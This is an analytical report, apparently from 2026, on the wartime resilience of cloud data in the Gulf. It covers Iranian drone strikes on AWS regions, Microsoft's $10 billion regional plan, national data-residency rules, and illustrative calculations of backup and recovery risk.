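or about one in a hundred. This is ten million times the first figure, and almost all of it comes from the attack. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, because one cause disables parts that were meant to back each other up. A fourth zone in the same area would cut the risk from independent faults to one in a trillion and leave the total at about 1 percent. So would better generators or cooling in every building.

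The same invented figures show what a copy in another region adds. In this example, the second region also has a 0.001 chance of being lost to an ordinary fault. An attack that destroys the first region has a one-in-five chance of also destroying a second region in the Gulf, but no chance of reaching one in Europe.

| Where the copies are | Chance of losing them all in a year, without an attack | Chance with a 1% risk of attack |
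|---|---|---|
| One zone | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 90 |
| Three zones in one region | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 100 |
| Three zones and a second Gulf region | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 500 |
| Three zones and a European region | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 100,000 |

If an attack is possible, using three zones instead of one barely reduces the risk of total loss. A copy in Europe makes that risk a thousand times smaller, while a copy elsewhere in the Gulf reduces it only to a fifth. The result depends heavily on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows. But for three zones in one region, any attack risk much above one in a billion outweighs the risk from the ordinary faults that the zones guard against.

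Unlike in the example, Iran did not destroy all three UAE zones on the same day, and the separation between them may still save some data. A customer with a second copy in mec1-az3 may eventually recover its data, but one that relied on mec1-az2 alone will not. By mid-September, however, the first customer could have been waiting more than six months. It might meet its recovery point objective but miss its recovery time objective by half a year.

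CircleID concludes that customers who need protection against the loss of several zones must keep recoverable copies or running systems outside the region. The events of March suggest that customers in the Gulf should keep them outside the Gulf altogether. A company that ran its systems in mec1-az2 and kept its only backup in Bahrain would have followed CircleID's advice and had copies in two countries, but Iranian drones damaged both regions within 18 hours. The company would have lost both copies for good unless it had moved its backup out of Bahrain in the following weeks.

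## The September 2026 investment plan and the reasons for keeping it

Microsoft announced its Gulf plan on 23 September, eight days after Amazon announced permanent data losses. Amazon's losses had shown that a few drones could permanently destroy data in a cloud region, and Microsoft was promising to put more computing within drone range. The size of the risk it was taking depends on how much of the money was new, which can't be determined from the headline figure.

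### The announcement

Microsoft chose to announce the plan during the week of the United Nations General Assembly in New York, when many heads of government are in the city. Combs (2026), in *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*, called the plan a "new framework" and quoted Smith as saying that the Middle East had an "opportunity to lead" in the AI boom. Microsoft titled its own post that day *Microsoft strengthens its commitment to the Middle East by investing in technology, digital resilience and people*. The word "people" refers at least partly to training. Microsoft will continue a programme to improve the AI skills of more than 4.2 million people by 2030, according to 新浪网's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设* (2026), a Chinese portal's copy of a Jiemian News report.

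TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) describes the $10 billion as "capital and operating expenditure", so it includes running costs as well as buildings and chips. Geo News reported that Smith told Reuters it reflected both the "ongoing build-out of infrastructure and also the expansion of operations in the region". A further $400 million is for cables, according to ServerNews.

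The plan covers the four Gulf states where Microsoft had already opened, built or announced a cloud region before the war, so it expands on Microsoft's prewar plans without adding a new country. It does not include Bahrain, where Amazon's customers lost the most, or Oman.

Smith said he could not break the sum down by country or project, citing factors that included security. In November 2025, however, the company had published separate figures for data centres, running costs and its stake in G42 under its UAE programme, and said it believed in "being transparent about our investment details". The war is a good reason to withhold a list of new sites and their values, which would help anyone choosing targets. Security is a weaker reason for withholding the country totals, because Microsoft already publishes the city or province of most of its Gulf cloud regions, and an attacker would learn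 little from knowing that Kuwait was to get, say, $800 million. But the totals would let each government see how it ranked against its neighbours, which Microsoft may have wanted to avoid.

The company also plans to work with two state-backed AI firms. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025, and Qatar's set up Qai that December. Both are meant to build domestic AI capacity, much as G42 does for the UAE. Smith said Microsoft was working with them "in selected areas that are priorities for them" and did not plan capital investments in either. Microsoft is more closely tied to G42, in which it has a stake and a board seat. Without a stake in Humain or Qai, it would lose less money if one of them failed, but it also has less influence over what they build and whose technology they buy.

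Microsoft also attached environmental aims to the plan. ServerNews reports that the company will favour cooling systems that consume no water where possible, try to return more water than its Middle Eastern operations use, and work with regulators and utilities to increase the supply of carbon-free electricity. Because the Gulf gets most of its drinking water from coastal desalination plants, a data centre that uses little water is also less exposed if a plant stops.

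### How much of the money is new

Microsoft had already promised to spend more than $7.9 billion in the UAE from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. The $10 billion probably covers a different period, in which case the $2.1 billion difference between the two sums is not a valid measure of the increase.

Geo News gives the new plan's period as "between now and 2030", which suggests that it began in late September 2026. By then almost nine months of the UAE programme had passed, and Microsoft must have spent part of the $7.9 billion. The end date is also uncertain. TradeArabia's "through 2030" includes all of that year, but "by 2030" and "between now and 2030" could both mean the end of 2029, when the UAE programme ends.

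钛媒体's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*, a brief item on a Chinese technology news site, states that the $10 billion includes the $7.9 billion. This would settle whether the two figures overlap if the $10 billion were counted from January 2026. It fits poorly with a plan that starts in September, because money already spent cannot be part of what Microsoft still intends to spend. The item may mean only that the total includes the UAE programme, or what remains of it.

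The table shows how much difference the dates make, assuming Microsoft spends the UAE money at an even rate of just under $2 billion a year and continues at that rate in 2030 where the plan includes that year.

| Period of the $10 billion plan | UAE spending at the pre-war rate | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to end of 2029 | $6.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| September 2026 to end of 2030 | $8.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
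| January 2026 to end of 2029 | $7.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| January 2026 to end of 2030 | $9.9 billion | $0.1 billion |

The last row is hard to believe, because Microsoft could not open a region in Saudi Arabia, build one in Kuwait and run a third in Qatar for $100 million over five years. The figures in the other three rows are all possible, and the largest is more than twice the smallest.

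The assumption of even spending is a guess. Microsoft may have planned to spend heavily in the first year, because it expected the first of 200 megawatts of new UAE capacity before the end of 2026 and had received its larger chip licences only in September 2025. If it planned to spend half of the $7.9 billion in 2026, it would have had about $5 billion left in late September, and the first row would leave $5 billion for everything else instead of $3.5 billion.

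The remainder in the right-hand column still includes the cost of Microsoft's prewar plans to open the Saudi region, build the Kuwaiti one and keep the Qatari one running. Subtracting that cost would give the amount Microsoft added after the war began. Microsoft has not published the cost of those plans for the years to 2030, so nobody outside the company can calculate the increase, which could be several billion dollars or close to nothing.

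Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was keeping its pre-war investments and was "in fact adding to them", which means the $10 billion total includes both earlier commitments and some new money. If Microsoft has kept its UAE programme, as he says, then between about half and four fifths of the total is money it had promised the UAE before the first strike.

Warner described Microsoft as "accelerating" its investment in the Gulf, and Smith called it "an aggressive spending schedule". Spread over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, $10 billion comes to about $2.4 billion a year for four countries, only modestly more than the roughly $2 billion a year Microsoft had already planned for the UAE alone. If the plan runs only to the end of 2029, the rate is about $3.1 billion a year, which fits Smith's description better.

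### The plan beside Microsoft's other spending

In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put Microsoft's planned capital spending for the year at about $170 billion. The Gulf plan's $2.4 billion a year is about 1.4 percent of that. The Gulf share of capital spending is lower, because the $2.4 billion includes operating costs and the $170 billion does not. Operating costs and the cost of goods sold make up 30 percent of the UAE programme for 2026 to 2029. If the new plan has the same split, its capital spending is about $1.6 billion a year, or 1 percent of the company's total.

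Microsoft will spend about $10 billion on capital projects every three weeks in 2026. In April, it announced a $10 billion plan for AI infrastructure in Japan alone, according to ServerNews. Warner called the Gulf investment "a drop in the bucket" compared with global AI spending, but also a vote of confidence in a region whose technology ambitions the war had put in doubt.

Microsoft can also easily afford the plan. In late October it reported far more cash flow than analysts had expected and forecast strong cloud growth, while soaring infrastructure costs were pushing some rivals to raise more money from investors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). A company in this position can take a risk in the Gulf that would be reckless for a smaller one. But the small share also makes the plan weaker evidence of confidence,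 because Microsoft might go ahead even if it believed there was a serious chance of losing some of these buildings.

### Why Microsoft kept its plans

In the Reuters interview, Smith spoke more about what the money would do than about why the risk was worth taking. He described an infrastructure programme already under way, growing operations, and help for Gulf governments in protecting critical data. He also said Microsoft had supported its local partners from the first week of the war. His implied argument is that the conflict has not removed the region's need for computing and has increased its need for protection. He did not estimate the danger or say what would make the company stop.

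Demand is the reason Microsoft gave most clearly before the war. "We're seeing an explosion in demand here", Smith said in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest $7.9 billion in AI infrastructure and talent*. The war could have raised or lowered that demand. Some companies will have moved their systems to Europe and may never bring them back, while others may have decided that their own server rooms were even less safe than the cloud. The growth forecast from October does not show which effect was larger, because it covers Microsoft's whole cloud business and the Gulf is a small part of that.

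Data residency rules make some of the demand much more durable, even without an AI boom. A bank or ministry that must keep its records in Qatar cannot move them to Microsoft's Dutch or Irish data centres, even now that Doha has become dangerous. If Microsoft left Qatar, that customer would use another provider there or its own machines, and Microsoft would lose it entirely. The same applies in any of the plan's four countries that have such rules.

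Leaving would also break up Microsoft's sales network. In late 2025 it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, and 1,400 partner firms there with nearly 45,000 professionals. Many of these firms make money by installing and adapting Microsoft's products. If local Azure capacity stopped growing, they would have good reason to learn Amazon's or Oracle's products instead, and Microsoft could not easily win them back after the war.

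Governments are the second major reason for keeping the plan, though the evidence is indirect. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, reviewed the UAE programme when Microsoft presented it. The Abu Dhabi Media Office publicised the review and said that the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 reinforced the partnership. Neither its account nor Microsoft's describes the agreement as an obligation to spend a set amount, so Microsoft could probably cut its budget without breaking it. A cut would do Microsoft more political than legal harm. The company had also promised to train a million people in the UAE by the end of 2027, and had begun a scheme with the authorities for 120,000 government employees.

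Microsoft had also made promises in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. It had confirmed the timing of the Saudi opening only eighteen days before the war (Microsoft, 2026), and it had announced the Kuwaiti region alongside a partnership with the government. These governments are large customers, and they write the data rules, issue the permits and control much of the electricity supply. AI is central to their plans for an economy after oil. Oral (2026), in *Microsoft Körfez'e 10 milyar dolar yatırıyor*, expected Microsoft's money to speed up the region's race to become a technology centre. A company that withdrew in the first year of a war could expect these governments to be less welcoming when it asked to return.

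Microsoft's behaviour in the Gulf also affects what it can sell elsewhere. The company has spent years telling governments, from Kyiv to Brussels, that they can depend on it in a crisis, and a retreat from Dubai would have given them reason to doubt this. No document shows that Microsoft considered this risk, but Smith made many of those promises himself and is unlikely to have overlooked it.

The American chip licences explain part of the decision in the UAE and very little elsewhere. Permission to ship chips to the UAE is useful only if Microsoft installs them there. Giving it up would waste the work of getting it, and a later administration might not grant it again. But Microsoft can still use any unshipped chips in the United States, where it needs no export licence. The licences it has described do not cover the other three countries, and Geo News listed access to advanced chips among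 the Gulf's remaining difficulties.

Gulf governments hope cheap energy and abundant land will attract the hyperscalers, as Geo News noted. Cheap power is a limited advantage for AI computing, however, because the chips cost so much more than the electricity. An illustrative rack of AI chips that costs $4 million and draws 140 kilowatts all year uses about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. If electricity in the Gulf is three cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than at the alternative site, Microsoft saves about $37,000 a year, or 0.9 percent of the price of the rack. A 1 percent annual chance of losing the rack to an attack would cancel that saving. Cheap power can therefore hardly justify a Gulf site during a war, though it might in peacetime. Getting a large power connection quickly may be worth more than the lower price, since developers in parts of America and Europe wait years for one.

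Amazon's losses may also have encouraged Microsoft. For most of 2026, Amazon, its largest rival, was telling customers to leave its regions in Bahrain and the UAE. A UAE company that could not legally send its data abroad had to find another local provider, and Microsoft had three availability zones in Dubai. Yet there is little evidence that many customers switched. Amazon said that most of its affected customers had resumed operations in other regions, presumably its own. Potential customers could also see from Amazon's losses what might happen to Microsoft. The losses help Microsoft only if customers believe it would protect them better than Amazon did, which is one commercial reason to put resilience at the centre of the plan.

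Finally, Microsoft did not have to commit the whole $10 billion in September. A company building data centres over four years buys land, buildings and chips in stages, and the chips, the most expensive part, come last. If Iran resumed its attacks on the UAE in 2027, Microsoft could finish a building and leave it half empty. Its existing data centres there, on which it had spent most of $4.6 billion by the end of 2025, would face the same danger whether or not it built more. Keeping the plan therefore cost fairly little at first, let Microsoft stop later, and preserved its position in four countries, which it would have given up at once by cancelling.

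Microsoft kept the plan mainly because its customers are tied to their own countries and it wants to keep the governments as partners. These two reasons explain the most because they apply in all four countries. The chip licences also help explain the decision in the UAE, but cheap power explains little.

### The case against

Every site in the plan is within Iran's reach, and a data centre is an easy target because it cannot move, its location is hard to hide, and a fire in one part can put the whole building out of use. Estimates of the cost of an Iranian Shahed drone usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. In the first days of the war, the UAE failed to intercept about one drone in sixteen. If that rate held, and the drone that got through hit its target, an attacker could expect to strike a data centre worth hundreds of millions of dollars with less than $1 million worth of drones.

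The risk also grows over the life of the plan. Suppose a site worth $1 billion has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed each year. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so the site has to return five percentage points more than a safe one to be equally attractive. The chance of losing it by the end of 2030 is about one in five. If the annual risk is 1 percent, that chance is about one in 24, which a rich company might well accept. Nobody knows which annual figure is closer to the truth. The lull in the UAE since May supports the lower figure, but the April ceasefire lasted only three months.

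Insurance may not cover such a loss, because ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude acts of war. Companies can buy separate cover against war and political violence, but insurers can raise the price or refuse to renew it after an attack. Smith did not mention insurance in the interview. Very large companies often carry such risks themselves, and Microsoft could afford to do so for a few buildings. A payout would not bring back customers' records, and new chips might take months to arrive.

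The war has also worsened a shortage of construction materials and components for data centres, according to ServerNews. A dollar spent in 2027 may therefore buy less capacity than Microsoft assumed when it made its plans in 2025. Part of the additional spending Smith mentioned could reflect higher prices for the same buildings.

A more troubling objection is that an attack could harm Microsoft's customers more than Microsoft. Amazon could easily afford the charges it waived, but some of its customers permanently lost data. If Microsoft lost a data center, it could afford to replace the building, but a clinic or small firm with no copy elsewhere could lose everything it had stored. A company deciding where to build will give less weight to losses that fall on others. More capacity in Dubai or Dammam will also attract more data to those cities, and some customers will not pay for a copy outside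 the Gulf. The plan could therefore benefit Microsoft while increasing the amount of data that a single attack can destroy.

This objection is stronger against AI chips than against ordinary cloud services. A Qatari ministry's cloud service has to be in Qatar if the law requires it, and the realistic alternative may be a less well protected server room. AI models can be trained almost anywhere, and even answering users' questions rarely requires a nearby chip, since a model takes a second or more to write a reply and the trip to Europe adds perhaps a tenth of a second. The case for putting AI chips in a war zone therefore depends on customers whose data may not leave the country, the politics of the licences and the power supply. The plan is fairly easy to defend if most of the $10 billion is for cloud services that must be local, and much harder to defend if most of it is for AI chips that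 could do the same work in Sweden, but outsiders cannot tell which is true without a breakdown of the spending.

They cannot audit the pledge as a whole either. It is for "more than" $10 billion, combines lasting assets with running costs, and has unclear start and end dates. Microsoft's annual reports give no separate figures for the Gulf. The company could build less than planned, spend more on salaries, electricity and support, and still say in 2030 that it had met the pledge. It could also move money from one country to another without anyone noticing.

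Outsiders can track some parts of the programme. Customers will know when Saudi Arabia East opens, and Azure's public list of regions will show whether a Kuwaiti region follows. The 200 megawatts that Khazna is due to supply in the UAE should start coming online by the end of 2026. Outsiders can use these milestones to check whether Microsoft is carrying out its pre-war plans, but not to measure how much it has added to them.

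### What rivals did with their Gulf plans

Amazon has the best reason of any company to leave the Gulf, because it lost customers' data in two Gulf countries, but so far it has stayed. In September it was still repairing its UAE region, though it left open whether it would rebuild in Bahrain. According to iFynx, it was also still aiming to open its Saudi region in December. Amazon had announced that region, its largest pre-war project in the Gulf, in March 2024, with more than $5.3 billion of investment.

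Microsoft's decision looks less exceptional because Amazon, which had a very different experience of the war, also kept building. This suggests that demand and political ties in the Gulf weigh heavily for any large provider. It also means that Microsoft could not have counted on a rival pulling back. If Microsoft had paused in Saudi Arabia, Amazon might have opened first, in a market where Google and Oracle already had working cloud regions.

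Google and Oracle had less to decide, because their main Saudi sites were open before the war. Oracle has kept selling its regions in Jeddah and Riyadh for disaster recovery despite the damage to its building in Dubai. Jeddah, on the Red Sea, is more than 1,000 kilometres from Iran, much further than Dammam. But it is closer to the Houthis in Yemen, who hit an oil depot in Jeddah in 2022. Keeping an existing region open is weaker evidence of confidence than starting a new one, because the company has already spent most of the money.

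OpenAI's partners have made the largest single commitment. In May 2025, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, an AI data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The single campus would have five times the capacity Microsoft and G42 announced in November 2025, so G42 has far more at stake in Abu Dhabi's safety than Microsoft does. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026, and the actual opening date will be a better guide to their confidence than another announcement.

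A company can also enter the market without building much infrastructure there. ServerNews has reported that, since the war began, the French AI developer Mistral has joined with Humain to introduce sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia and other Middle Eastern countries. A developer that supplies models to a local partner can leave that partner to own the data centres and bear the risk of attack. Microsoft's work with Humain and Qai, in which it holds no stake, is closer to this approach than its work in the UAE, where it has chosen to own much of the infrastructure that an attack could destroy.

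## What Microsoft's resilience programme offers governments and customers

Microsoft began its wartime resilience work in the Gulf months before it announced the spending plan. Geo News reported that Smith told Reuters the company had supported local partners with digital resilience assessments in the first week after 28 February. He did not give the number of assessments, the partners' names or the findings, so the claim rests only on his statement.

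An assessment of this kind usually lists an organisation's systems, ranks them by how long it can manage without each one, and traces where the copies are. The assessor then compares how long a real restoration would take with the organisation's recovery objectives. An assessment doesn't fix anything by itself, but the timing could have made it valuable. Amazon's customers in mec1-az2 lost access to their data on the second day of the war. An Azure customer in Dubai who learned on the fifth day that all its copies were there could still send one abroad.

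As far as public records show, Microsoft has not reported war damage or lost service at any of its three open Gulf regions. The most direct evidence is a moderator's reply to an AWS customer on Microsoft's question forum. On 2 April, the customer asked whether Azure was working normally in the UAE, because their company might need to move systems there from AWS within a week (Xiaofeng, 2026). The moderator said that neither UAE North nor UAE Central had any outage or service impact. The reply covers only a single day and does not include Doha.

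Microsoft's silence is weak evidence that its Gulf data centres had no faults, because cloud providers report many faults only to the customers affected. Amazon began notifying affected customers privately on 4 March, and Azure also reports smaller incidents through each customer's own account. A fault in one building in Doha could have stayed private, but the loss of a whole zone for weeks would have been much harder to hide. Amazon's outage soon appeared in the incident logs of companies that rent its machines, such as Alkira and Red Hat, and no similar entries have come to light for Azure. Microsoft has therefore probably avoided a major wartime outage in the Gulf. This does not show that its zones would survive an attack like the one on Amazon's, because there is no public sign that a drone has ever hit them.

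### The parts of the September initiative

The initiative that Smith described in September goes further than assessments. Geo News mentioned readiness and the protection of critical data. ServerNews reported wider commitments on data sovereignty, uninterrupted services for government bodies, and more cyber defence work in the Gulf. 新浪网 described the programme as data protection, business continuity and cooperation on cybersecurity. None of these accounts links any part of it to a specific product, so the last column of the table is inferred from existing Azure products.

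| Part | What Microsoft has offered | Does it bind Microsoft? | Azure functions that could deliver it (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Help for Gulf countries in preparing for disruption | No known duty | Tools that check recovery plans and run drills |
| Critical data protection | Help in keeping important data safe | No known duty | Zone-redundant storage, replication to another region, backup abroad |
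| Data sovereignty | Wider commitments than before | Existing terms on storage location do; terms of the new commitments unknown | Sovereign cloud, encryption keys that the customer holds |
| Continuity of government services | Uninterrupted services for government bodies | No known recovery time; standard terms exclude war | Failover to another region, systems that run locally when disconnected |
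| Cyber defence | Expanded operations and expertise for governments | No known duty | Threat detection, backups that an intruder cannot alter |

The promise of uninterrupted government services is the most ambitious of the five, and the one whose legal force matters most. Microsoft's standard service-level agreement, which sets the uptime it guarantees to Azure customers, excludes failures caused by war. For other failures, it usually offers a credit against the bill. A ministry that lost its systems in a drone strike would have no claim under the standard terms, and the new promise would help it in court only if its contract included it. In Europe, Microsoft wrote its promise to fight shutdown orders into government contracts. Press accounts of the Gulf plan mention no similar contract terms.

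*Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the Australian government signed a memorandum of understanding covering secure cloud services, cybersecurity, AI and the protection of critical infrastructure. Such memoranda usually record intentions that neither side can enforce. A Gulf government that wanted firmer commitments could insist on a contract that sets recovery times for named systems, reserves machines in a named foreign region and requires a full rehearsal every year. Microsoft would presumably charge for the reserved machines, since they might sit idle until needed.

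### Tools for readiness and data protection

Microsoft's general advice to Azure customers has moved closer to the problem the Gulf faces. *Beyond availability zones*, a Microsoft blog post of 17 November 2026, describes a team whose application runs across several zones and whose managers ask "what happens if we lose the entire region?" It warns that regions differ in the services, infrastructure and capacity they offer, and that residency rules may exclude some. A customer therefore cannot assume that the nearest foreign region will run its systems.

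The post also introduced Azure Infrastructure Resiliency Manager, a tool that identifies the parts of an application and how they depend on each other, compares the setup with the customer's recovery objectives, and suggests changes. The version for zone failures became generally available in November. The version for losing a whole region was still in gated preview, almost nine months after Amazon's Bahrain region began to fail. Customers had to apply for access, and it covered only 15 Azure services at first. They could already use an older service, Azure Site Recovery, to copy virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share physical hardware, to another region and start them there. Many applications also depend on databases and network settings outside their virtual machines.

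Azure's zone-redundant storage keeps synchronous copies of data in three zones, and its geo-redundant storage sends another copy to the paired region. Microsoft says this copy typically lags by less than fifteen minutes, but it guarantees no maximum delay in the standard version.

The name "geo-redundant" can mislead a customer in Dubai, whose paired copy goes only as far as Abu Dhabi. Customers in Qatar Central cannot use the option because that region has no pair, and the same will be true of the Saudi region if it opens without one. These customers have to set up their own copying to a region they choose. Microsoft wrote in November that business continuity was moving "away from fixed region pairs and toward choice", and it is adding options to Azure Backup that let customers pick where their recovery data is kept. If those options work from the Gulf regions, they will fill a gap that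 matters more there than in Europe, where a region's pair is usually also in a peaceful place.

The customer still has to choose the distant region and pay for the copy, and accounts of Microsoft's initiative do not suggest that the company has taken over either task. Giving every government customer a free encrypted backup outside the Gulf would do more to protect critical data than assessments would. Microsoft did something similar for Ukraine, paying for much of the move itself. The Gulf governments are far richer, so Microsoft has less reason to give them the service free.

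### Sovereignty and continuity

Microsoft's sovereign products address a different worry, that a foreign company or government could read a state's data or cut off its access. TechAfrica News (2026) reported on 25 February, three days before the war, that the company was offering organisations in the Middle East a private cloud that could work in "highly secure or isolated environments". According to TechEconomy, the offer includes Azure Local, which runs a customer's systems on its own premises, and Microsoft 365 Local, which does the same for email and shared documents. Customers can also run AI models on hardware they control. In October, *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reported new controls over encryption keys, cloud operations and AI work, also with support for disconnected sites.

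Azure Local can run while disconnected, so a ministry that uses it can keep issuing permits during a war even if the cables out of the country fail or Microsoft's control systems become unreachable. The ministry can also put the machines in a basement or a military site, which an attacker would find harder to identify than a large commercial data centre. But if the building holding the only copy of its data burns, the ministry is in the same position as Amazon's customers in mec1-az2. Running its own machines also means the ministry loses the benefit of Microsoft's engineers and spare parts and has to keep trained staff.

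A ministry that controls its encryption keys can store data in another country without letting the host or Microsoft read it, which makes copying data abroad more acceptable. The keys need the same protection as the data. If a missile destroys a machine room in Doha that holds the only set of keys, the ministry will be unable to decrypt its copy in Europe.

In *Microsoft UAE chief on AI agents, Copilot data and GITEX 2026 demos* (Dina, 2026), Amr Kamel, who runs Microsoft's UAE business, said that local computing capacity gives organisations more control over their data, helps them comply with regulations and makes critical services more resilient. He is right that it helps when a cable breaks or a foreign court issues an order. But when a whole cloud region is lost, his argument conflicts with the lesson Microsoft drew from Ukraine, that data centres inside a country's borders do not meet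 the needs of a war. The two positions are compatible only if the customer has both a local system and a copy abroad, and Microsoft's Gulf marketing gives much less attention to the copy abroad.

Continuity also depends on software that every region may share. Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, suffered an outage in November 2026. *Microsoft 365 outage underscores enterprise resiliency issues* (Gross, 2026) advised technology chiefs to rely on several providers and improve their response to incidents. A faulty update can stop a service even when every data centre is intact, and a second Azure region might receive the same update. Protection against this may require a fallback from Amazon, Oracle or a local firm. Microsoft has little commercial reason to recommend one, so a government that relies on Microsoft for its resilience assessment may also want an independent one.

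### Cyber defence

The Gulf states have also faced more cyberattacks since the war began. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that daily attempts against the UAE had risen from roughly 200,000 to as many as 700,000. Such counts often include automated probes that pose little danger, so they do not show that the harm rose as much. Fortune also reported that defenders had stopped a wave of sophisticated attacks on the UAE's financial sector. The country's Cyber Security Council said that criminals were increasingly using AI to develop their techniques.

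Cyber defence belongs in a resilience programme because damage by an intruder can spread to replicas that a drone cannot reach. Azure can store backups that nobody, including the customer's administrators, can change or delete for a set period, and these would survive such an attack. Microsoft can also watch for attack methods it has seen used against customers elsewhere, which a single ministry cannot do. But its assurance agreement with G42 binds only those two firms and does not entitle a Kuwaiti or Qatari ministry to any particular response when an attack begins.

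### Data residency rules in the four countries

Whether a Gulf organisation may keep a copy of its data abroad depends on the type of data and who regulates the organisation. Some rules require a copy at home, but a bank subject to them may still be able to hold another in Frankfurt. Others forbid the data from leaving the country, so a hospital subject to them has to keep every copy within range of the same attack.

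| Country | Main rules | Room for a copy abroad |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | The 2021 personal data law allows transfers to countries with adequate protection and in certain other cases. It does not cover government data, or health and banking data with their own laws. A 2019 law bans the storage of health data abroad unless a ministerial decision allows it. The central bank requires banks to keep their master records in the country. | Wide for many companies, narrower for banks, very narrow for hospitals |
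| Saudi Arabia | The personal data law allows transfers on conditions, including that they do not endanger national security. The central bank expects banks to use clouds inside the kingdom unless it explicitly approves one elsewhere. | Depends on the regulator's approval in sensitive sectors |
| Qatar | The 2016 privacy law generally tells organisations not to restrict flows of personal data across borders, unless the processing breaks the law or could cause serious harm. Regulators set tighter rules for banks and state data. | Wide for many companies, narrower for banks and ministries |
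| Kuwait | The telecommunications regulator sorts data into four tiers and requires the two most sensitive to stay in the country. | None for the two upper tiers without an exemption |

The rules constrain agencies most in Kuwait, where Azure has no region yet. An agency there with data in the upper tiers cannot put it in Microsoft's public cloud. The new region would make this possible, but all the agency's Azure copies would then be in one region. The agency could add a machine running Azure Local in another part of Kuwait, but the country is small enough for one wave of drones to reach both sites.

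A hospital in the UAE can use two Azure regions, Dubai and Abu Dhabi, but no others unless an exception applies to its records. A bank has more freedom, since having to keep its master record in the country does not by itself rule out a second copy abroad. It may still need the central bank's approval and its customers' consent to send confidential data abroad. These conditions protect customers in peacetime, but meeting them can take too long once bombing has started.

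There is no public record of a general wartime exemption from these rules in any of the four countries, though regulators may have given permission privately. Amazon advised customers to leave its Gulf regions, so some of those with residency obligations probably either found a domestic provider or received consent to move abroad. Organisations cannot plan around permissions given privately to others. Ukraine's cabinet took sixteen days to let state systems use foreign clouds. A Gulf government could avoid such a delay by publishing an exemption now, with a provision that it takes effect automatically when an attack disables a cloud region.

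The Gulf's data-embassy laws mostly aim to attract foreign data to the region, not to move Gulf data abroad. A Bahraini decree of 2018 lets foreign customers keep data in Bahrain under the law of their home country, and the draft Global AI Hub Law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would allow similar arrangements there. The Bahraini decree could have shielded a foreign customer's records in Amazon's Bahrain region from Bahraini courts, but the records would still have been exposed to Iranian drone attacks.

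A Gulf state that wants to protect its records needs an agreement with a host elsewhere, like Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg. Computer Weekly reported that some countries are exploring secure copies of critical data in trusted places abroad, including diplomatic premises. An ordinary embassy already has diplomatic protection and could hold a small server with the population register, but it would rarely have the power supply, cooling or staff to run all the government's services.

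### A national registry that loses its region

Suppose a Gulf state runs its civil registry in the country's only cloud region. The database holds four terabytes, and clerks add 300 births, marriages and other entries an hour from seven in the morning. A backup runs every midnight. At one in the afternoon, an attack destroys every zone in the region. These invented figures show how the location of the second copy changes the result.

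| Second copy | Entries lost | Time until the registry reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup in the same region | All of them | Unknown; staff have to rebuild the records from other sources |
| Nightly backup elsewhere in the country | 1,800 | About two days in a foreign cloud, or possibly months at home |
| Copy abroad that lags five minutes, with no machines ready | 25 | About a day |
| Copy abroad that lags five minutes, with standby machines running | 25 | About an hour |

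A nightly backup in the same region meets any rule about keeping data in the country and would have been enough after a clerk's mistake or a single server failure, but it is useless after this attack. The registry might recover some of its contents from hospitals, courts and citizens' own certificates, but that could take years.

If the backup is in a ministry building outside the region, the state loses only the last six hours of entries. It then needs somewhere to run the database. Sending four terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours, and staff need the rest of the two days to set up machines abroad, load the data and check it. If the law forbids running the registry abroad and the cabinet takes sixteen days to change the law, as Ukraine's did, the registry is closed for eighteen days.

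Waiting for servers in the ministry's own country could take much longer, as Amazon's months of repairs in the UAE show. The ministry could try to buy its own servers instead, but it would be competing with every other organisation that had lost the same cloud region.

The copy abroad reduces the loss from 1,800 entries to 25. It shortens the closure to an hour only if the state also pays for machines that are ready to take over, has rehearsed the switch, and has given someone the authority to order it. At an illustrative two cents per gigabyte a month, storing four terabytes without standby machines costs $80 a month. The machines cost more, but still very little compared with the harm of a country being unable to register births or prove who is married.

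The five-minute lag assumes normal conditions, which may not hold when an attack begins. If an overloaded network stops the copying two hours before the region fails, the state loses 600 entries, even though its monthly report shows an average lag of five minutes. The state can reduce this risk by setting an alarm to warn staff when the copy falls behind, and by telling registry offices to keep paper forms until the foreign site has confirmed each entry. It should also keep the nightly backup as protection against intruders.

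### Why AI services are harder to move

The main difficulty in restoring the registry is getting the data, because any ordinary server can run the database. An AI service depends more on hardware, and can restart in another region only if that region has enough suitable chips that are not busy with other customers' work. The model itself is easier to supply. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer that in about 13 minutes. For widely sold models such as OpenAI's, the provider usually has copies in other regions already.

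At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the one-terabyte model abroad costs $240 a year. Reserving 64 AI chips to run it, at an illustrative $3 an hour each, costs about $1.7 million a year, or 7,000 times as much. Many customers will readily pay for the storage but decide against reserving the chips.

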